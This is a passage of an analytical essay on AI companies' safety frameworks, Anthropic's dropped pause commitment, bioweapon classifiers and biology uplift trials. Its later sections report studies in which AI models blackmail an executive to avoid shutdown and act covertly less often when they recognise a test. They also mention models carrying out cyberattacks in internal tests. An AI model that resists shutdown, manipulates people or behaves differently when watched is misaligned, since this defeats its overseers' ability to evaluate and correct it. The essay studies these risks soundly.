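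The last condition would stop companies that all had this clause from repeatedly undercutting one another, because none could make its safeguards weaker than those of the weakest company. But if that company had almost no safeguards, OpenAI would have to do only slightly better, and its own judgement about the overall risk would be its main constraint.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without announcing anything. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the existing risk from other companies' models. A careless release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate without OpenAI having to invoke the escape clause.

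Google similarly considers the added risk from releasing its own model likely to be low if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. It does not promise to tell the public when this reasoning affects a decision.

This makes some sense for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from an unprotected model gains little from a second one. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because one company's dangerous system doesn't make another company's system safer. Google seems to recognise the difference, since it doesn't list rivals' behaviour among the factors for judging safeguards against misaligned models. It does consider rivals when deciding how well to protect its model weights. For a model that could fully automate its AI research, Google recommends very strong security but insists that the whole field adopt it.

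These provisions allow the least careful company to influence what the others consider acceptable, which is the opposite of the pressure Karnofsky hoped for.

### Outside grades and disputes over compliance

Two groups that want stricter safety practices graded the companies in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta and xAI a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored how well companies managed risk and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two earliest adopters of safety frameworks, ranked highest in both assessments. Neither scored well, though both groups may grade harshly.

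Grades like these depend heavily on what companies publish. Disputes about particular releases show more about whether the promises are binding. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them.

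In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a more technical complaint about OpenAI, alleging that it had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Of the framework's three High thresholds, only that one requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and it requires them before large-scale internal use. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act alone over long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

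The watchdog had the more natural reading. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the danger, but doesn't make it a condition for applying the safeguard. OpenAI may have been right that the model posed little danger, but it was interpreting its own rule when the rule became inconvenient. OpenAI was no longer the only judge of its compliance, however. The watchdog alleged a breach of a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The state's attorney general can enforce it.

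The framework had more effect that August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. The company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This requirement, written 16 months earlier, helped to delay parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level.

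It was an imperfect test because the framework calls for a halt in development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. AI agents had also just attacked Hugging Face, which gave OpenAI a separate reason to stop and tighten security.

OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, 11 days after announcing its concerns about Astra, it was still promising the update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In late September, after Astra's release, it was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The old rules made OpenAI slow down, but it had to work out much of what they required while the model was in development.

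### Bioweapon classifiers

Anthropic's best claim to have changed what other companies do, and not only what they publish, concerns bioweapon classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. One kind checks the user's request, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off. They add protection because a request worded to fool the main model must also get past the classifiers.

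Anthropic publicly described its classifier method in January 2025. In the version it tested, the classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24% and only slightly increased how often it refused ordinary requests. That May, Anthropic activated them for its most capable model under ASL-3, the third safety level in its framework. It has since judged the burden of the whole set of safeguards reasonable.

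OpenAI deployed a monitor for biological risks when it released o3 in April 2025. In August, xAI described filters for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says that some companies have adopted classifiers similar to its own.

The order of events only partly fits the idea that Anthropic led and others followed. Anthropic described its method first, but OpenAI had its monitor running a month before Anthropic activated its classifiers. OpenAI's April framework also required protection against misuse before the release of a model rated High. Around the same time, models at several companies were gaining enough knowledge of biology to need such protection. OpenAI would probably have built something similar even without Anthropic's example.

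Anthropic more plausibly contributed by helping to show that the safeguard was practical. It published figures for the overhead, then ran classifiers on a leading commercial model without losing its customers, which made it harder for others to argue that the burden was too great. An outside group could not easily have shown this, because it would have needed a popular frontier model and real users. Classifiers are therefore better evidence for Karnofsky's case for staying at the frontier than the frameworks are, since METR could propose frameworks without building a model.

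Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, did very well on tests of whether it would help with bioweapons, refusing 98% of requests on one benchmark. This doesn't show that Meta copied Anthropic's classifiers, because training the model itself can also produce a high refusal rate.

Classifiers also don't protect open-weight models, because people can run the weights without them. If a developer such as DeepSeek adopted Anthropic's method on its own website, the copies that other people run would still be unprotected.

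## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

In 2022 Karnofsky wrote that a company would find it hard to go back on a public promise, even if its own employees wanted to. He later led the rewriting of one of the best-known promises in AI safety, Anthropic's commitment to stop training and deploying models when it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

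Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause is the clearest test of Karnofsky's claim, because the commitment was public and potentially very expensive to keep, and Anthropic had built its reputation on caution.

### What Anthropic promised

The first policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that models would need once they became dangerous enough. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined. Anthropic later explained that it had hoped to know more by the time those levels mattered. If a model was about to need the next level's safeguards before they were ready, the company would pause. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

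Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened in version 2 of its policy, from October 2024. According to GovAI's comparison, version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. Version 2's condition was much easier to meet. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate the risk.

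From October 2024, an ordinary careless competitor was therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise to pause. But the company put the clause allowing this in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

Anthropic had also loosened other parts of the policy before 2026, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and later that month it activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not a few employees stealing a model, but it narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

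### What version 3.0 changed

The old policy presented all its safeguards as things Anthropic would do. The new one separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
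| Helping experts make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
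| Dramatically speeding up research | Ambitious security projects, full records of AI development, alignment tests, outside review | Make a strong argument that even leading states and malicious insiders could not use the systems to cause catastrophe |

According to GovAI, RAND's Level 4 security would protect model weights against state-level attackers. Anthropic had planned on that kind of security for its more capable models, but now says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone.

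Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of public document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

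A small part of the pause commitment survived in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development if it has a highly capable model, clearly leads everyone else and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and it cannot match them. These conditions will rarely hold in a close race, because the first no longer applies once a rival catches up, and the second does not apply if even one competitor with such a model cannot make the argument.

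Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that a crossing was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. Although the timing looked convenient, Karnofsky had been pushing for the policy rewrite since February 2025, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not use the change to avoid giving that explanation.

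### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic begins by arguing that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. A rival's dangerous model would threaten the world even if Anthropic's were perfectly safe. That is true, but it doesn't excuse any risk that Anthropic itself adds.

Anthropic also argued that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the ability to do useful safety research. This depends largely on the length of the pause, because a company that stops for a month to finish a safeguard probably stays near the front, while one that stops for two years does not. Anthropic acknowledged that no such situation had arisen yet but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

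Karnofsky meant the longer kind of pause, because he thought Anthropic could not build the highest safeguards by itself. RAND had judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would reach the capabilities that called for protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought it could be ready in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

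The engineering claim is hard to dispute. But Karnofsky also wrote that he had doubted from the beginning that companies could achieve such security if powerful AI arrived soon. He had supported the goal anyway, hoping people would work towards it and find some solution later. Anthropic could therefore have warned the public much earlier that it might not be able to keep this part of the promise.

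The remaining premise is that harsh consequences distort a company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the business. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure and wanted to remove it. Ambiguous test results made the problem worse because they often let a company defend either answer.

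His account is credible because it reflects badly on his employer's old arrangements, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop its commitment to pause. The company could have let someone with no stake in the answer decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Even without the penalty, a company preparing to sell shares has other good reasons to call its models safe.

### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause alone

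Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind these policies. He says his goals were to make companies build safeguards urgently, to try out practices governments could later require, and to build agreement about the dangers. A substantial voluntary pause without government backing was never a core goal. METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue in some circumstances if others were racing ahead dangerously. The company would first have to exhaust other ways of stopping them, and then tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

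Many people had understood Anthropic's promise differently. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit serving the AI safety community, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. They contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not pushing capabilities forward and invited him to hold the company to it. Another critic said people had made career decisions because of the promise.

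Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but he was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what, and he could not recall hearing such promises himself. Critics pointed out that his 2024 paper on if-then commitments described delaying development when safeguards were not ready. He also suggested in it an escape clause for cases where less careful rivals were close to building better models, so the paper is consistent with his account too. Habryka thought Karnofsky had been consistent, and complained instead about what other employees had said.

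Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later warned publicly about extinction, had defended the old policy for stating clearly when the company would pause. He now said he had been describing the policy's text, not claiming that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

The critics have the stronger case. The escape clause was in the footnotes, but Anthropic's summary of its promise did not mention rivals. The October 2024 revision widened the clause, yet in it the company wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. GovAI also concluded that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

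Karnofsky's 2022 claim was partly right, because dropping the commitment took what he described as a year of slow, laborious work, even though he was Anthropic's main internal adviser on the policy. But once Anthropic had dropped it, the company suffered little visible harm beyond losing some people's trust. Nine months later, investors bought about $81 billion of its shares.

### Objections to the new policy

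GovAI worried that other companies would also weaken their promises, though Google and Meta announced no such change that spring. Karnofsky thought little would be lost, because he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy.

OpenAI's partial pause in training Astra six months later counts against his argument. OpenAI had other reasons to stop, but a rule in its own framework seems to have influenced an expensive decision, as supporters of Anthropic's old policy had hoped such rules would.

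Another objection is that a pause would have warned the world, because stopping work on a valuable model would have given governments strong evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously. GovAI doubted that a report calling the risk unacceptable would have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway. Karnofsky replied that in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist while helping its competitors. He also thought a company that was winning could call for a general slowdown more credibly than one that had dropped out. He could imagine future circumstances in which a lone pause would be right, but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

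That reply is a good argument against pausing in February 2026 but a weaker one against having any commitment to pause. Nobody can observe how governments would have reacted, and a company that waits to decide until a pause may be needed will decide under the commercial pressure Karnofsky described.

Critics also said that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should advocate more strongly for regulation, because if no company can safely slow down alone, only governments can solve the problem. GovAI thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of this. One commenter complained that Karnofsky agreed AI safety could not be left to the companies but said so only briefly in a very long post. A defender of the policy replied that publishing the risks, describing what the industry needed and seeking outside reviewers were all ways of making regulation possible.

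Anthropic has since moved towards the critics' position. Its Roadmap of 19 October 2026 added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

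GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the policy and compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. GovAI preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. The researchers also valued the new reports, especially because these cover models that the public cannot use.

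GovAI had never thought a pause very likely, so it considered the removal a smaller loss than many critics did. It also suggested modest promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals in its Roadmap, or a board vote before it deployed models above a certain capability.

### What the old policy achieved

The clearest success was the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic activated in May 2025. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something like the old policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required that resistance.

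The promise also helped coordinate the work. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that partners selling Anthropic's models used the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and many disagreed about what was dangerous. The public goal gave them a shared reason to cooperate. Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why it thought the safeguards were sufficient, and employees later hesitated to weaken anything if they would have to explain the change in the next edition.

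Karnofsky was less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a model's very large weight files. But he worried that the focus on stolen weights had drawn attention away from basic security improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

The protection against weapons also had a large gap. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so this was less dangerous than leaving the classifiers off for everyone. But the gap lasted 11 months, nearly all of the safeguards' first year. The public learned of it from Anthropic's second Risk Report.

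### Conditional promises or direct limits

The argument over Anthropic's policy revived a disagreement from about 2023 over what people worried about AI should ask of governments. Habryka and others wanted direct limits, such as a cap on the computing power a company could use to train a model. Karnofsky favoured conditional limits, which would apply only if models became dangerous. He hoped people who doubted the danger could accept these too, since they would not expect the conditions to be met.

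Habryka estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money went into the conditional strategy, especially evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research and work on company policies. Others thought his estimate was too high because it left out technical research on misalignment, and said METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier.

The two men also disagreed about what governments had been willing to consider. Habryka thought there had been less interest in conditional rules than in direct ones. Karnofsky had seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs, and concluded that the weak political will of recent years counted even more heavily against people who wanted to pause immediately. Habryka replied that he had never expected much support so early, and had thought a short pause would be useful mainly because it would make later ones easier.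 One participant who had once disagreed with Habryka conceded that his view of these policies had held up better.

The conditional strategy produced laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. But Karnofsky acknowledged that governments had not come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions, the requirement that would have replaced Anthropic's promise. Supporters of direct limits won no comparable law, but they also had far fewer people and less money. The record therefore doesn't show which strategy would have worked better with equal effort.

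### The policy after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. None of the revisions restored the pause commitment.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; stated that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
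| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new weapons; changed when Anthropic reports on individual models |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the threshold for AI research; let fewer employees see unredacted reports; required Anthropic to disclose redactions |

Version 3.2 clearly strengthened outside oversight. Before it, Anthropic chose its own reviewers after consulting the trust, and the trustees could not demand a review. Version 3.4 was more mixed. Anthropic had said readers could trust its redactions partly because many employees would see the full report and could object. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest of its regular staff. Anthropic made this change to protect sensitive information as it grew, but the change weakens employees' ability to check the redactions.

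Under the research threshold, Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would normally expect in two. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the rate of progress has doubled if a single year brings about that much.

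In July, Anthropic added that to cross the threshold, AI must make progress faster than it was before, not just faster than it would have been without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools kept it at its usual speed, they would have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a process in which each improvement speeds up the next, and steady progress is not good evidence of that.

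The reasoning is fair, but Anthropic changed the threshold when its models were already close to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects frontier developers to rewrite a threshold or find a way to ignore it whenever a model crosses it but seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour the threshold anyway.

Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. By April it had launched its planned security projects and finished an internal report on data retention. In October, almost three months early, it met a harder goal by building an automated system to search for jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards and comparing the results with those of outsiders it paid to find jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic sets these goals and judges whether it has met them, so they are easier to adjust than the old requirements.

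### Risk Reports and outside reviews

Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run in October 2025, assessed the danger of the company's models acting against human wishes. Karnofsky was one of the authors, and METR reviewed the report. The first full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, appeared with version 3.0. Anthropic published a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview in April. Its second full *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August, just inside the six-month limit.

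In a report in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited recent security incidents, including one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It also revealed that staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which outsiders would have had trouble learning otherwise.

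Outside reviews also appeared, although Anthropic had not yet met the conditions under which its policy automatically requires them. It must arrange a full review if its models cross the research threshold and it redacts so much that readers cannot properly judge its conclusions. Since version 3.2 it must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever the trust asks for one. Karnofsky defended the strict conditions for automatic reviews, arguing that outside review was new and risky for the company. A reviewer can use private evidence to criticise Anthropic in public, and the company cannot easily answer without revealing that evidence. He also thought it would be hard to find qualified reviewers with no personal or financial ties to Anthropic. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create such reviewers by committing to work with them.

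METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards.

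The reviews of the August report were less independent than the full reviews described in the policy. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. In a full review, the reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish any criticism. Under the policy, full reviewers should also comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR's two reviews came out 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published the August report.

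In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic had written publicly that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

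### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Under the old policy, a declaration like this would probably have forced a pause or a major slowdown, because Anthropic would have needed security against state-backed attackers. The new policy calls for measures Anthropic had already planned, such as security research and closer monitoring of its own AI development. The surviving promises to delay probably don't apply either, since Anthropic has close rivals and cannot show that all of them have contained the risk. Anthropic did pause the general release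 of new advanced models at the end of the month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but it did so voluntarily.

The declaration partly supports Karnofsky's argument about honesty, because Anthropic announced that it had crossed a major threshold when crossing it no longer triggered a pause. But legal risk may explain the announcement just as well, since a company selling shares can be sued if it hides important facts from investors. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's judgement because it did not let METR publish some of the evidence, including the forecasts for future models.

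Anthropic's models now count as highly capable under its policy. If the company heavily redacts its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, it will have to commission a full outside review even if the trust does not ask for one.

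## Whether the dangers stayed hidden

Anthropic had trouble judging whether its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, and it had earlier met a similar difficulty with biological weapons. Karnofsky's picture depends on dangers that are real, severe and hard to see. His essay is about misalignment, not about terrorists who use AI, but researchers have worked especially hard to measure the biological danger, which makes it a good case for seeing how much testing can settle.

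### Biology tests that could only rule the risk out

Companies used to check for biological risk mainly with written questions, which a model can answer in minutes. A model that knows less than a biologist probably can't coach a beginner through making a weapon, so a low score was good evidence of low risk. A high score is much weaker evidence of high risk, because a beginner also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. By early 2025 the scores were high. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

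Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before determining whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The company was still investigating and said it might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

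Studies with human participants had mixed results on "uplift", the improvement that people get from using AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares these studies, reports that in a controlled trial of planning, Opus 4 improved people's results 2.53-fold and the smaller Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift when it tested eight people in a real laboratory, but a trial that small could detect only a huge effect.

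### The laboratory trial

Anthropic later wrote that it had looked for better evidence by supporting an extensive laboratory trial, which it did not name. The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had to work out how to do five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though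 the virus in the trial was harmless. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The results surprised almost everyone.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI and the internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
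| Median forecast before the results | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people finished, four with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The AI group appeared to do somewhat better on the smaller steps. In that group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight handicap) to 2.62 (a large benefit). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

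One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills people can learn only by doing it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA task and found that this was only part of the answer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right pieces of DNA, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and the success rate among them was 41%.

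People who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with, so 41% could be too high for the rest. Still, if the models' mistakes held people back, better models should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Beginners already gain a lot from AI when the work is entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as beginners with only the internet.

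### Why the case for joint action stayed weak

Anthropic was unsure how high the risk was, because its models passed most of the quick tests but the slower evidence did not show that the risk was high. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it would have evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too. Because it was unsure itself, it had little to persuade them with, and it gave this as one reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

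Models changed faster than researchers could study them, so more research did not solve the problem. One trial took four people more than a year to set up. A member of the research team wrote for METR that four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks it ran. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had moved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, so the results covered models that were no longer the best available.

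The METR post suggests running such trials about twice a year and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later reveals a problem, which it cannot do once it has released the model's weights.

Even a clear result might not have caused much alarm. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports 77 experts' and skilled forecasters' estimates of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median estimate was 0.3%, falling to 0.2% once they knew the results. It would rise to only 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed.

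An extra 0.4 percentage points on the chance of losing $1 trillion is small, but it adds $4 billion to the expected loss. An estimate like this is enough to justify a modest precaution, such as Anthropic's decision to switch on its classifiers. A long delay for every developer is a much greater burden, and the people asked to bear it will want proof.

Ambiguity also makes it hard to judge what people are doing with the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological cases. In one, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic banned accounts connected with this kind of research because the scientists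 had got around its regional restrictions and disguised their purpose, but it was not certain what they intended.

Karnofsky was therefore right that a danger can be hard to measure, but the reason he stressed was that models might hide their abilities, and nothing in the trial suggests that one did. Measurement was hard because beginners used the models badly, the models gave some bad advice, and the experiment took too long. Some dangers are easier to measure, since tests clearly showed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

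### Models that recognise a test

With misalignment, the test itself can change the result. This is Karnofsky's King Lear problem, and in 2022 it was mostly a theoretical worry.

In June 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model read messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test and 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real.

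The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. The scenario was also contrived to leave the model few other ways to avoid a shutdown. But a gap of more than eightfold is too large to ignore, and it is in the direction Karnofsky feared.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, also tested whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against deception before it acted, then tested it in more than 180 environments unlike those it had trained on. Covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

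That result is less impressive because the model's written reasoning often mentioned that somebody might be evaluating it. When the researchers changed how aware the model was of being tested, it acted covertly less often if it recognised a test and more often if it did not. They could not rule out that this awareness explained some of the thirtyfold improvement.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases much like the test improved a model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, even though those conversations looked very different from the test. This training reduced the model's misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

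Alignment training can therefore carry over to new situations, but a developer may not know in advance which kinds of training will. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote in December 2026 that such training "often generalizes poorly". A company that chose its training method by the score on a single test could easily pick one that had only taught the model to pass that test.

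These experiments support Karnofsky's premise better than the biological trial does. They also show a limit to it, because the researchers detected the problem, partly by reading the models' written reasoning. That method works only as long as the models write down what influences them.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

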